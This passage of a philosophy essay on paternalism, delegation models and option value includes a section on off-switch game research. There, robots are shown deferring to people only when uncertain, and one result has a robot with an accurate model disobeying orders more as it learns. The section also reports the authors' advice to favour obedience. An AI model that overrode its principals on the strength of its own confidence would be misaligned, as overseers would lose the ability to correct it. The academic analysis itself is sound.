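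The error is easier to identify with pensions, because almost everyone wants to retire eventually and live decently. But a company can correct much of this error by changing the default, so the study supports Thaler and Sunstein's nudges at least as well as it supports compulsion.

Conly replies that nudges and education leave too many people making the mistake. About 20% of American adults still smoked when she wrote, despite health warnings and expensive cigarettes, and she thinks most of them probably wished they didn't. She also thinks nudges are "the worst of both worlds", because they manipulate people instead of reasoning with them and still let them choose badly.

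Whether she is right depends on how many errors the softer measures leave. Suppose a new default raised the share of employees in the right plan from 80% to 90%. The average value would rise from 88 to 94, and removing the choice would add only another 3. If compulsion itself lowered that value by 5 and the default did not lower it, compulsion would be better than doing nothing but worse than the default. Smoking supports Conly's argument better than pensions do, because so many people still smoke despite the softer measures.

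She also tries to limit the burden of compulsion. Like Sidgwick, she would rather act against sellers. For example, she would stop companies from making cigarettes rather than punish smokers. She doubts that paternalism would weaken people's judgement. Following Aristotle, she argues that people get better at making good decisions by making them, even under guidance. That is plausible when a rule guides someone through a decision, but less so for the woman with the restaurant, who would learn nothing from a fake error message.

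Conly would not let governments choose people's spouses or careers, because nobody can predict well enough which couples will be happy or who has talent. She mentions the film studio RKO's verdict that Fred Astaire could not sing or act and could "dance a little", and J. K. Rowling's twelve rejection slips. She adds that being kept from a marriage or a dream job would be a great loss. Much of her case depends on our inability to predict, so if an optimiser could predict marriages reliably, only the couple's loss would count against letting it arrange them.

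### The comparison with an ideal regulator

Conly's evidence that people choose badly also applies to regulators. The economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the "nirvana approach", which compares a flawed real institution with an ideal one when the actual choice is between flawed institutions. In *The Nirvana Approach to Paternalism* (2014), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Christopher Freiman applies this criticism to paternalism. He leans utilitarian and would pull Mill's man back from the unsafe bridge, but he opposes paternalism in practice. He argues that a paternalist must show both that citizens choose badly and that officials choose better.

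Freiman expects officials to do worse. He suffers for mistakes about his own health whether he or an official makes them. Officials also face pressure from lobbies. He imagines a case where banning raw milk from small farms would greatly benefit a well-organised dairy industry and harm everyone else a little. Even if the evidence showed that raw milk was safe, an official might keep the ban because it was politically convenient.

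He also doubts that some of the supposed errors are errors. A motorcyclist may prefer the wind in his hair to the safety of a helmet, and nobody proposes to ban driving to the cinema, although watching a film at home is much safer. Conly could answer that the motorcyclist doesn't fully understand the danger. She wants regulation to serve people's own values, so the two disagree partly about what riders would choose if they did.

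Conly accepts that regulators have the same biases as everyone else, but she thinks they judge better when they are not facing the temptation themselves. A legislator deciding whether to ban cigarettes does not have to resist lighting one. Her point and Freiman's are both plausible, because someone who won't live with the result of a choice is less tempted to choose badly but also has less reason to take care. Neither point shows which effect is larger. If officials picked the wrong pension plan 25% of the time, replacing the employees' judgement with theirs would lose 3 instead of gaining 9.

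A defender of the removal argument can reply that the optimiser is assumed to be better than the person. Demsetz's objection applies to anyone who assumes an ideal regulator and then recommends a real one. The removal argument is about what would follow if an agent met its premises, and the failings of real officials show only that those officials don't meet them. Friedrich Hayek, one of liberty's best-known defenders, conceded that there would be little case for it if people were omniscient.

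With this reply the argument still holds, but it is less useful to a legislator, who has to decide whether a particular optimiser is better. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that the optimiser is right 95% of the time and that it is right only 70% of the time. Removing the choice would gain 9 in the first case and lose 6 in the second, for an expected gain of 1.5. If removing the choice also did more than 1.5 in harm, he would have a reason to leave people free to choose, despite the 50% chance that the optimiser is right 95% of the time.

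Many people will still feel that the optimiser should not interfere, however good it is. Following Goodin, a utilitarian might reply that moral intuitions developed in ordinary circumstances, so when a far-fetched case makes utilitarianism look wrong, the intuition may need to change. People may distrust the optimiser out of a habit they learned from dealing with fallible officials. That would explain the feeling without showing that it is mistaken, because people might also object to interference for reasons unrelated to fallibility.

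### Which premise to deny

Some people deny that an optimiser chooses better because they think they know things about their own lives that it cannot find out. Others deny that removing an option does less harm than the errors it prevents, because they value keeping options open while there is still more to learn. People who think that running one's own life is part of living well regard losing the choice as a loss of welfare.

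Those who see freedom as a limit on what may be done to people deny that only welfare matters. Sidgwick argued that treating freedom as an absolute end could not justify the laws on personal security, property and contracts that modern states agree on. His argument counts against making freedom the sole purpose of law, but it may not rule out a narrower limit on paternalism. The God Machine is an imaginary computer that infallibly prevents serious wrongs, so its critics cannot object that it makes mistakes and must dispute another premise.

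One can also accept all four premises and reject the conclusion, because they imply only that removing an option is better than leaving people alone, not that it is the best policy. If the bank phoned the woman and she read the accounts and changed her mind, the call would protect her money as well as the fake error message would.

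## When the optimiser knows less than the person

The bank knows more than the woman about what will happen to her money, but much less about how she would feel in ten years if she had never tried. Liberals have long treated this kind of ignorance as a reason to let people choose for themselves, even though some will choose badly.

### Mill on self-knowledge and learning from mistakes

Mill made the familiar points that people know and care most about their own happiness, but he also argued that they have to make errors to learn and to make a way of life truly their own. In his Pomona College notes, Michael Green finds this treatment of bad decisions the most interesting part of Mill's case.

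Mill had already said something similar about opinions. He thought people do not properly understand a true belief until someone argues for a false one, and that without this challenge the belief becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth". But he accepted that arithmetic is different, since nobody teaches it by asking pupils to compare valid rules with invalid ones. Green finds it hard to say exactly why opinions need the comparison when arithmetic does not. The exception matters here because investing well is partly arithmetic, and a saver who can learn to read accounts on a weekend course does not need to lose her savings to learn it.

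The lesson also has to come early enough to be useful. Suppose a woman of twenty-five loses £500 in a friend's café, and the loss teaches her to ask for the accounts next time. If she would otherwise have had a one in ten chance of losing £40,000 later, the early mistake saves her £4,000 on average, and an optimiser that maximised her welfare over her whole life would let her make it. The woman with the restaurant is already forty and about to lose most of what she has, so she would have little money left to invest more wisely.

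Green himself notes that some errors are permanent and that other people, especially one's parents, sometimes do know better. He thinks Mill has to reply that these are exceptions, and that society, unlike a parent, would correct even predictable mistakes badly. That may well be true of Victorian officials, but it would not be true of an optimiser that knew people as well as a good parent does.

Mill's other argument is that everyone else can learn from a person's "experiments in living". He thought society should put up with people's errors to leave room for these experiments, because its progress depends on the innovations of a few eccentric geniuses. Green points out that Mill had few compelling examples of laws that prevented them. Mill opposed banning alcohol, but it is hard to see what new way of life a ban would prevent. Green suggests he should have added the social restrictions on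 women. These are a better example, because a society that keeps women out of the professions cannot find out what they would do there.

### Hayek on what nobody knows

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued for freedom on the grounds that officials share everyone else's ignorance. The Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market organisation, published a long extract as *The Case for Freedom* (1960). In Hayek's view, a society uses far more knowledge than any one person could hold, so the gap between its wisest and most ignorant members is small by comparison. People use this scattered knowledge by adjusting to one another. Since we rarely know in advance who knows best, he wanted many people to try things independently and competitively.

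Hayek concluded that people must also be free to do things that look undesirable. He imagined a society that acted only on the best knowledge available and prohibited every attempt that seemed wasteful. Such a society might eventually predict the results of everything it did and never be disappointed, but only because it had stopped learning. For Hayek, a freedom that covers only good choices fails because nobody can tell beforehand which choices are good. This is a different reason from the one that applies when the optimiser is infallible.

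He also thought that a freedom might be most valuable when hardly anyone wants to use it. Suppose that a thousand people open restaurants that look likely to fail. They lose 40 each on average, but one of them discovers a way of running a restaurant that is worth 100,000 in total to everyone else. Blocking all thousand would prevent losses of 40,000 but forgo a benefit of 100,000. An optimiser that could identify the one success in advance would block the other 999, but one that could not should let them all go ahead.

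A utilitarian can accept this reasoning, because the optimiser is still maximising welfare. But the conclusion depends on the value of the discovery, which nobody can estimate without some idea of what it will be. If it were worth only 10,000, the optimiser should block every restaurant. Hayek said that his faith in freedom rested on the belief that it would release more forces for good than for bad. He accepted that some people who failed would deserve success as much as those who prospered. So his argument may give society a reason to let the woman invest without giving her any reason to be glad of it.

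### Hayek's concession and Henderson's reply

Hayek's argument for liberty rests on people's ignorance, so he conceded that there would be "little case for liberty" if people were omniscient. He added that the case would largely disappear if we knew how people would use their freedom.

If everyone were omniscient, people would make no mistakes out of ignorance, and an optimiser would have little to prevent except weakness of will. But if only the optimiser were omniscient, people would make as many mistakes as they do now, and it would foresee all of them. Removing the freedom to err looks most attractive in this second case, and Hayek's argument gives no reason to preserve that freedom there.

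In a 2017 Econlib post, the economist David Henderson argues that Hayek badly overstated the point. People without freedom are subject to government force, and Henderson sees no reason to expect that a government that knows exactly what people want will give it to them. He thinks freedom also protects people from having to serve someone else's purposes. Knowledge might make that danger worse, because a government that knows how much each person will tolerate can take more from her before she resists.

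Henderson's reply is about motives, so it does not apply to an optimiser that aims at people's welfare. But people can rarely be sure of an optimiser's aims. In the pension example, a benevolent optimiser raised the average value of an employee's plan from 88 to 97. A self-serving one that always gave her the worse plan would lower it from 88 to 40. She gains 9 in the first case and loses 48 in the second, so she should keep the choice if she thinks there is more than about a 16% chance that the optimiser is self-serving.

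### How much choice an ignorant optimiser should leave

Economists who study delegation can calculate how much freedom a given amount of ignorance justifies, which neither Mill nor Hayek could do. In their models, a principal decides which options to allow, and an agent who is better informed, but wants something slightly different, picks one of them. The principal cannot use payments to influence the choice. Bengt Holmström, whose work includes *On The Theory of Delegation*, began this line of research in the late 1970s. Most examples come from business, such as a head office deciding how much a manager who favours expansion may spend. The same mathematics applies if the principal is an optimiser, the agent is the person it wants to help, and they want different things because she makes a predictable mistake.

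Suppose a legislator wants to help people who invest in small businesses. Each saver has an ideal amount to invest, between nothing and £100,000, which depends on her plans and on how much the venture means to her. Only she knows these things, but enthusiasm always leads her to invest £20,000 too much. In units of £100,000, her ideal is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and she invests 0.2 more than that. Her loss is the square of the difference between what she invests and her ideal, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The legislator knows all of this except each saver's ideal.

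If he sets no limit, everyone misses their ideal amount by 0.2 and loses 0.2², or 0.040. If he makes everyone invest the same amount, the best amount is 0.5. Some savers then miss their ideal by as much as 0.5, and the average loss is 0.083. (When ideals are spread evenly up to a distance *d* on either side of an imposed amount, the average loss is *d*²/3.) If these were his only two policies, he should leave people alone, even though he knows they are all making mistakes.

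A cap works better than either. With a cap of 0.8, anyone whose ideal is below 0.6 invests as before, because she wants to invest less than 0.8. The other 40% of savers all invest 0.8. Their ideals lie between 0.6 and 1, so each is off by at most 0.2, and their average loss is 0.2²/3, or about 0.013. The average loss across all savers is 0.6 × 0.040 + 0.4 × 0.013, or about 0.029.

| Policy | Savers who choose freely | Average loss |
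|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0.040 |
| Everyone invests 0.5 | 0% | 0.083 |
| Cap at 0.8 | 60% | 0.029 |

No cap does better than 0.8. Raising a cap a little helps the people it stops whose ideals are above it and harms those whose ideals are below it. These effects balance when the cap equals the average ideal of the people it stops. With a cap of 0.8, those ideals run from 0.6 to 1 and average 0.8.

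The best policy therefore leaves most people's errors alone and stops only the largest investments. Errors in mid-sized investments are just as big, but the legislator has no good way to correct them. If he banned investments between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, savers who wanted 0.45 would drop to 0.4, but savers who wanted 0.55 would go up to 0.6. A cap can only move savers down, and no saver's ideal investment is so large that the cap would harm her more than her own enthusiasm would.

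This cap harms nobody. The saver most at risk from it, whose ideal is 1, would have invested 1.2 and now invests 0.8, so she is 0.2 away from her ideal either way. But this depends on everyone being equally enthusiastic. If half of all savers invested exactly the right amount, the best cap would rise to about 0.86, and it would still hold back careful savers whose ideals were higher than that. They would have the same kind of complaint as the employees who would have picked the better pension plan but got the worse one.

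As with pensions, a softer measure might do better than the cap. A warning that halved everyone's excess to 0.1 would reduce the average loss to 0.010, a much bigger improvement than the cap makes.

### How better information removes the choice

Now suppose the legislator has data on each saver and can set a separate limit for each. He knows that one saver's ideal lies between 0.3 and 0.7 but has no idea where. By the same reasoning as before, the best cap for her is 0.2 below the top of that range, which is 0.5. But she always wants to invest 0.2 more than her ideal, so she would never choose less than 0.5. With the cap, she invests exactly 0.5 whatever her ideal is, so the legislator has in effect chosen for her.

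Her range was 0.4 wide, and the same thing happens with any range that wide or narrower. The table gives the best policy for different widths, assuming every ideal in a saver's range is equally likely.

| Width of the range | Chance that a saver chooses freely | Average loss under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.029 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.019 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0.013 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0.003 |

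Hayek's opponents therefore need to assume much less than omniscience. An optimiser that knows a person's ideal to within a range of 0.4 can be wrong by up to 0.2, so its error is never larger than her own and is usually smaller. The threshold is always twice the person's error, so people who make smaller mistakes keep some choice for longer as the optimiser learns more. Someone who invested only 0.05 too much would keep some choice until the optimiser knew her ideal to within a range of 0.1.

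An optimiser might also overestimate what it knows. Suppose it thinks a saver's range is 0.4 wide and imposes the midpoint. She still does better on average than if she chose freely, provided the true range is narrower than about 0.69. If the true range is wider, she does worse. So imposing the midpoint can still help her when the optimiser is somewhat overconfident, but not when it knows almost nothing about her and thinks it knows a lot.

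An optimiser that acted in secret would not need any of this information. Each saver reveals her ideal when she picks an amount, because it is always 0.2 less than the amount she picks. An optimiser that quietly invested 0.2 less than she asked for would reduce her loss to zero. If she found out, she would start asking for 0.2 more, and the trick would stop working. The calculation that favours a cap therefore assumes that the optimiser announces its rules and keeps to them. A bank that is willing to send fake error messages can infer people's ideals from their choices and then override those choices, so its initial ignorance does not protect people.

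### When a cap is the wrong limit

The worked model relies on convenient assumptions, and different ones lead to different limits. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, worked out the best set of options for a much broader class of cases and found that an unbroken range is best when the two parties' preferences are similar enough.

Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, credits Kováč and Mylovanov with proving in 2009 that a cap is the best policy when every value is equally likely. Jia then gives an example in which a cap is not the best policy. Half of the people have an ideal of 0.4, the other half have an ideal of 0.9, and everyone wants 0.1 more than their ideal. If only 0.4 and 0.9 are on offer, people who want 0.5 choose 0.4 and people who want 1 choose 0.9, so nobody makes a mistake. The best cap, 0.9, lets the first group take 0.5. A short menu can therefore work better than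 a cap if the optimiser knows that people fall into distinct groups, as they might with pension plans.

The optimiser may not even know which ideals are common. For this case, *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that it minimises the largest possible loss, and shows that the best fixed rule is complete freedom if people's excess is no more than half the range of ideals, and no freedom if it is larger. In the savings example, nobody loses more than 0.040 under complete freedom, whereas someone could lose 0.25 if 0.5 were imposed on everyone. The cap at 0.8 gives the same guarantee as complete freedom, but a lower cap would not.

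An optimiser that decided by lottery could guarantee slightly more welfare. He and his colleagues give an example in which people's excess is 0.5. The optimiser imposes 0.25 with a probability of one third, and otherwise lets people choose anything from 0.5 to 1. This reduces the largest expected loss from 0.25 to about 0.19. When the excess is only 0.2, their formula gives a reduction from 0.040 to 0.039. People might reasonably object to a law that made their freedom depend on a lottery for so small a gain.

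Even when an optimiser should leave people no choice over a single decision, it may have reason to leave them some choice over several decisions together. If people's excess is 0.5 or more, the best policy for any one decision is to impose an amount. But in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022), a person who faces two such decisions does better with a fixed budget to divide between them. Suppose a saver has two businesses to invest in and exaggerates both equally. Her bias doesn't distort her view of which one deserves more, so her knowledge is still useful for dividing the money. Imposing 0.5 on each gives an average total loss of 0.167, and letting her divide a budget of 1 halves it to 0.083.

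### Limits that people would choose for themselves

The principal in these models can also be the same person at an earlier time. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies people who expect to be tempted to overspend but also to learn something about their needs before they spend. Such a person would do best to fix all her spending in advance if she faced only temptation, and to leave every choice open if she expected only new information. Because she expects both, she wants to rule out some of her later choices and keep the rest.

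In the model, a person's need for money now varies, and only she finds out what it is. When she decides how much to spend, she gives the future less weight than she thought it deserved when she was planning. Suppose that her need is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and that temptation makes her give the future only 80% of its proper weight. If her need is 0.8, she spends as much as an untempted person would with a need of 1. Since a need of 1 is possible, her spending could pass for a sensible response to her circumstances. But if her need is above 1.2, she spends more than an untempted person would with even the greatest possible need, so no circumstances could justify her spending.

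Amador and colleagues prove that, as long as people's needs have some upper limit, the best policy always includes a minimum level of saving. The minimum restrains the biggest spenders, including some whose spending could have been justified. In this example, it restricts her whenever her need is above 1, which is half the time. Stronger temptation raises the minimum and leaves her less choice. If she gave the future half its proper weight or less, the best policy would fix her spending completely. As in the savings example, how much choice people should keep depends on how large their errors are relative to how much their circumstances vary.

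If high levels of need are much rarer than slightly lower ones, the planner can do better than a minimum alone by also banning some options in the middle. More people move down to the next allowed level of spending than move up, so the ban reduces overspending overall.

A person could impose such a minimum on herself by putting money into an account she cannot touch until later. That would not be paternalism, because she would have agreed to it. Amador and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a parent who thinks a child gives too little weight to schooling, and find conditions under which the parent should set a minimum amount of schooling. The child has not agreed to this, but the welfare calculation is the same in both cases. Anyone who thinks consent matters therefore needs a reason from outside that calculation.

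They also apply it to people who ignore the effects of their choices on others, such as householders who don't consider how their houses look to the neighbours. A planner who counts everyone's welfare but doesn't know what upkeep costs each owner may do best to set a minimum standard and leave the rest to them. So the planner's ignorance can be a reason to permit some minor wrongs to others as well as self-regarding errors. It gives very little reason to permit serious wrongs, because a legislator can know that burglary is almost never justified without knowing the burglar's circumstances.

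### Machines that defer to people

Computer scientists reached a similar conclusion about machines. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot designed to do what is best for a person but uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she always decides correctly, letting her decide is worth 6, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. If she decides wrongly 30% of the time, letting her decide is still worth 3. If she is wrong more than 40% of the time, the robot does better to act without asking. If the robot is 95% sure that the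 action is good, it should defer only if she is wrong less than 5% of the time.

In this example, the robot should defer only if she makes fewer mistakes than it would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that is certain of her preferences should defer only if she is perfectly rational. They describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows it should drive there safely, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the robot's uncertainty as a random draw, made at the start of the game, whose result only the human knows.

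A follow-up paper, *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), considers a robot that receives many orders from the same person and gradually learns what she wants. If its model of her is accurate, it never does worse on average than a robot that obeys every order, and it does better unless she is perfectly rational. As it learns, it obeys her less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. This is the savings model again, with the range narrowing as the robot learns about her. The more irrational she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn, because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

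Later researchers have kept the comparison with total obedience. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that refuse unsafe orders, includes a robot that carries out every command, to measure the harm done by blind obedience. In one scenario, a supervisor tells a robot to lift a crate too heavy for it, and the robot can offer to fetch a dolly instead. This refusal is open, and the supervisor can still decide how to move the crate.

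Milli and colleagues were cautious about applying their result, because a real robot's model of a person will almost certainly be wrong in places. They found that a robot disobeys too often if its model leaves out something the person cares about, and that it may then do worse than a robot that simply obeys. A robot whose model includes extra, irrelevant features is more obedient, and still does better than one that simply obeys. They concluded that designers should err on the side of obedience for now. The bank could easily make the more dangerous mistake of leaving something out. If its model of the woman included her money but not her friendship, it would take any sacrifice for her friend as further proof that she was irrational.

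## Keeping options open: what it supports and what it does not

An optimiser that doesn't yet know what would be best for someone can sometimes wait to decide until it does. Economists call the expected gain from waiting "option value". Waiting helps only if the alternatives are still available later, so option value looks like a reason to leave people's options open, including ones that seem bad now.

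### What waiting is worth

Suppose a widower is deciding whether to sell his house and move to his daughter's town. There is a 30% chance that her employer will transfer her abroad, and she will find out in the spring. If she stays, moving is worth 10 to him and keeping the house is worth 4. If she leaves, moving is worth 2 and keeping the house is worth 8. Once he has sold the house, he can't buy it back.

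| Policy | Daughter stays (70%) | Daughter leaves (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move now | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Keep the house for good | 4 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Decide in the spring | 10 | 8 | 9.4 |

If he had to commit today, he should move. But if he loses nothing by waiting and then chooses correctly, he can expect 9.4 instead of 7.6, so the chance to wait is worth 1.8. A planner who compared only the two commitments would sell the house and lose that 1.8.

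Economists developed this idea in the 1970s while studying decisions about land and the environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can itself reduce the activity's net benefit. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, discussed whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. He argued that planners who replace uncertain values with averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

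*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the general formula for option value, which is the expected value of choosing the best option after learning the facts minus the expected value of the best commitment available today. Option value is never negative if the later chooser makes no mistakes, because someone who waits can always ignore what he learns and do what he would have done anyway.

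Waiting is valuable only if it brings new information, as Fisher stresses. If the widower would never hear about the transfer, he would gain nothing by delaying. An optimiser that already knew what the employer was going to do would gain nothing either, since it could make the right choice today. The argument from option value therefore depends on ignorance, as Mill's and Hayek's arguments do, and it gives an infallible optimiser no reason to keep options open.

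Waiting can also close off options. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD cost-benefit manual, discusses the argument that governments should postpone controls on global warming until the science improves. Postponing them avoids spending money that nobody can recover, but warming continues in the meantime and may also be irreversible.

The woman with the restaurant has a similar problem, because her friend needs the money by Friday. Letting the transfer through risks losing her savings for good, and blocking it ends her chance to invest. In the earlier figures, a thriving restaurant was worth 100 to her and had a one in twenty chance. If she could find out by Friday whether the restaurant would thrive, keeping the investment open until then would be worth 0.05 × 100, or 5. But nobody will know by Friday, so keeping it open has no option value.

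There is little evidence on how much option value matters in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica which found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that valuing the forests properly mattered much more. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost people attached to committing now, instead of learning more for a year, came to over 75% of the total they would pay. The chapter also warns against listing option value as one more benefit of a forest. Option value is a reminder to decide rationally, and a planner who counted it as a separate good would overstate the total.

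### Who makes the later choice

The widower gets 9.4 only if he chooses correctly in the spring. Suppose he chooses wrongly with probability *e*, perhaps because he talks himself into whatever his neighbours advise. A mistake lowers his outcome by 6 whether his daughter stays or leaves, so waiting is worth 9.4 − 6*e*. That is better than moving today, which is worth 7.6, as long as *e* is below 0.3, the chance that moving today would turn out to be a mistake.

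Now suppose an optimiser could make the decision for him in the spring:

| Who decides in the spring | Error rate | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| The widower | 10% | 8.8 |
| The widower | 40% | 7.0 |
| The optimiser | 5% | 9.1 |

If he would err 40% of the time, letting him decide in the spring is worse than selling the house today. But the optimiser could do better than either by waiting for the news and then deciding for him. Option value is a reason to keep the choice open, whether he or the optimiser makes it later.

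If only the person will receive new information relevant to a choice, she has a better claim than the optimiser to make it. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later, as when someone chooses a restaurant by its menu. Someone who knew which dish she would want would think a menu of fish and lamb no better than a menu with only that dish. A diner who strictly prefers the longer menu to either dish alone must therefore think she might want either.

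Kreps proved that anyone whose preferences over menus meet a few conditions behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. She values a menu by considering each taste she might have and adding up the values of the dishes she would pick. Suppose a diner is equally likely to want something light or something rich. Fish is worth 10 to her when she wants something light and 4 when she wants something rich, while lamb is worth 5 and 9. Either dish alone has an expected value of 7, but a menu with both is worth 9.5.

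According to Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995 that a model like this could represent freedom. Sher explains that people who are free to choose can adjust to the circumstances at the time, which they cannot do if they are given what someone else predicted they would want. This is a good objection to a planner who has to order everybody's dinner a month in advance, but a much weaker one to an optimiser that can judge a diner's appetite at mealtime as well as she can.

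### Why a certain error has no option value

Adding a soup that is worth 3 to the diner in either mood leaves the menu's value at 9.5, because she would never order it. More generally, one of Kreps's conditions is that if a dish adds nothing to a short menu, it adds nothing to a longer menu that includes everything on the short one.

An option that is certain never to be best therefore has no option value. This is a problem for anyone who uses option value to defend the freedom to err, since an error is by definition worse than something else the person could have done. Option value is a reason to allow choices that look like errors today but might turn out to be right. For example, keeping the house looks like a mistake on today's averages, but the widower has a three in ten chance of being glad he kept it. That reason applies to many of the choices a cautious official would want to block,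 but not to the woman's investment as the bank sees it on Thursday night.

If the person choosing later is fallible, an option that would certainly be a mistake can have negative value. Suppose a swindler also offers to buy the widower's house, and accepting would be worth nothing to him whatever his daughter does. If he would otherwise choose perfectly but has a one in twenty chance of falling for the offer, the value of waiting drops from 9.4 to 8.93. An optimiser that cared about his future choices should get rid of the swindler. Kreps's model excludes this case because he assumes that a set of options is always at least as good as any part of it. That assumption also fails for people who want to lock up their savings before temptation arrives.

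### Errors that destroy options

The 1974 papers were arguments for restriction. Arrow and Fisher concluded that in the cases they studied, an efficient policy would generally limit the activity that caused the damage. A landowner who is forbidden to clear a forest loses an option, but society can still choose between forest and farmland next year.

The same reasoning applies to people who are about to destroy their own options. Someone who dies in a motorcycle accident can make no more choices, and someone with an addiction may still have other options but find them very hard to take. The woman's savings could pay for a year off, a deposit on a flat or a stake in some other business. If the restaurant closes, she will have none of these. An optimiser that aimed to keep her options open would have a reason to block the transfer.

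The classic example is Mill's argument that the law should not enforce slavery contracts. He argued that we normally leave people's voluntary acts alone out of respect for their liberty, and that a man's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least bearable. But a man who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act, so Mill concluded that the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free."

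The point about evidence explains more of the case than the famous phrase does. A servant who can leave at any time but comes to work every morning gives fresh evidence each day that the job suits him, whereas a slave's presence shows only that he can't leave. So even if the man judged well when he signed, nobody could tell later whether the arrangement was still good for him.

Mill's remedy is also mild, because the courts just decline to enforce the contract. The man can still work for the buyer without pay for as long as he likes, and he loses only the power to bind himself. The equivalent for the woman would be a right to demand her money back, which would not help her much if her friend had already spent it on ovens.

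Mill thought this reasoning applied well beyond slavery. He suggested that perhaps only contracts about money should be completely irrevocable. Wilhelm von Humboldt had proposed that either spouse should be able to end a marriage just by declaring that they want to. Mill thought the law should leave people largely free to do so, but that a spouse who left could still wrong a partner or children who had come to depend on the marriage.

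An optimiser that cared only about keeping options open would go much further than Mill. It would have a reason to stop people from emigrating, having children or taking religious vows, since all of these are hard or impossible to undo. This would be a bad policy, because much of what people value comes from commitments like these. Commitments can also create options. Someone who spends her childhood practising the piano gives up other things she might have learned, but she can later choose among careers closed to people who never practised. Whether practising leaves her with more options or fewer depends on how one compares them.

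The argument for restriction is simpler when one person's choice takes away another's options. Sher quotes Jeremy Bentham on a man whose neighbour has tied him to a tree. Whether the legislator forbids this or allows it, one of the men loses some liberty. But forbidding it takes a single option from the neighbour, while allowing it takes nearly all of the tied man's options. Keeping options open is therefore a reason to prevent murder, kidnapping and most theft. It gives little reason to prevent rudeness or stinginess, which usually leave other people with about as many options as before.

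### Measuring freedom by counting

Many people think options are worth having even if they will never turn out to be best. Anyone who wants an optimiser to protect options for this reason, as some proposed measures of human power would have a machine do, has to be able to tell when one set of options offers more freedom than another. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three plausible conditions:

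- A person with only one option has no choice, so all sets with a single option offer the same freedom.
- Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- If the same new option joins two sets, whichever set offered more freedom before still does, and if they were equal they remain equal.

They proved that anyone who accepts all three must measure freedom by counting options. For example, the condition on single options implies that having only the train offers as much freedom as having only a car. If a bus is added to both sets, train and bus offer as much freedom as car and bus. Having only the bus also offers as much freedom as having only walking, so if a car is added to both, car and bus offer as much freedom as car and walking. Train and bus therefore offer exactly as much freedom as car and walking, and similar steps work for any two pairs.

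Three options offer more freedom than any two for a related reason. Train and bus offer more freedom than the train alone. If walking is added to both sets, then train, bus and walking offer more than train and walking. Since all pairs offer equal freedom, the three options also offer more than any other pair. Repeating these steps for larger sets makes the number of options the only measure of freedom. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this principle "naive".

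The condition on adding the same option fails when options are alike. Suppose one town has only a train and another has only a blue bus, and both then get a red bus. By this condition, the towns still offer equal freedom, but most people would think that a train and a bus offer more freedom than two buses that differ only in colour. An optimiser that had to preserve the number of a person's options could exploit this by blocking the woman's transfer and offering her a second savings account that differs from her first only in name.

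Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected that counting ignores how good the options are. It implies that three terrible options offer as much freedom as three excellent ones, so a condemned man who may choose between hanging, shooting and poison would be as free as a student with places at three good universities. The problem arises from the condition on single options, which makes a man who can only be shot as free as a student with one place. Sen thought that a measure of freedom had to take some account of what people prefer.

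This is harder than it sounds. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* examines Sen's suggestion and finds that the combined ranking is fully consistent only if the person's own preferences already favour sets that offer more freedom. A simple rule shows the kind of inconsistency that can arise. Suppose we rank one set above another if it does better on both the number of options and the value of the best one, and treat the two sets as equal if these measures disagree:

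| Set | Number of options | Value of the best option |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 4.5 |

Set A ranks equal to set B because A has the better best option but B has more options. B ranks equal to set C because C has the better best option but B has more options. We would therefore expect A to rank equal to C, but A has both a better best option and more options than C.

One solution is to rank sets of options by their best option and break ties by counting how many equally good best options each set contains. This rule is consistent and gives a sensible result in the case of the condemned man. But it assigns no weight to an option that is worse than another, so it does not support the freedom to make self-regarding errors.

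Another approach is to value a set of options by the attributes it offers. Sher builds on work by Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe, who assign a value to each attribute that matters, such as being fast or cheap, and add up the values of all the attributes that at least one option in the set has. If being cheap is worth 2, being fast 3 and being comfortable 2, a town with one cheap bus scores 2. A second cheap bus adds nothing, whereas a fast and comfortable train raises the score to 7. This solves the problem of the coloured buses, but somebody still has to decide which attributes matter and how much, and counting options was attractive partly because it avoided that decision.

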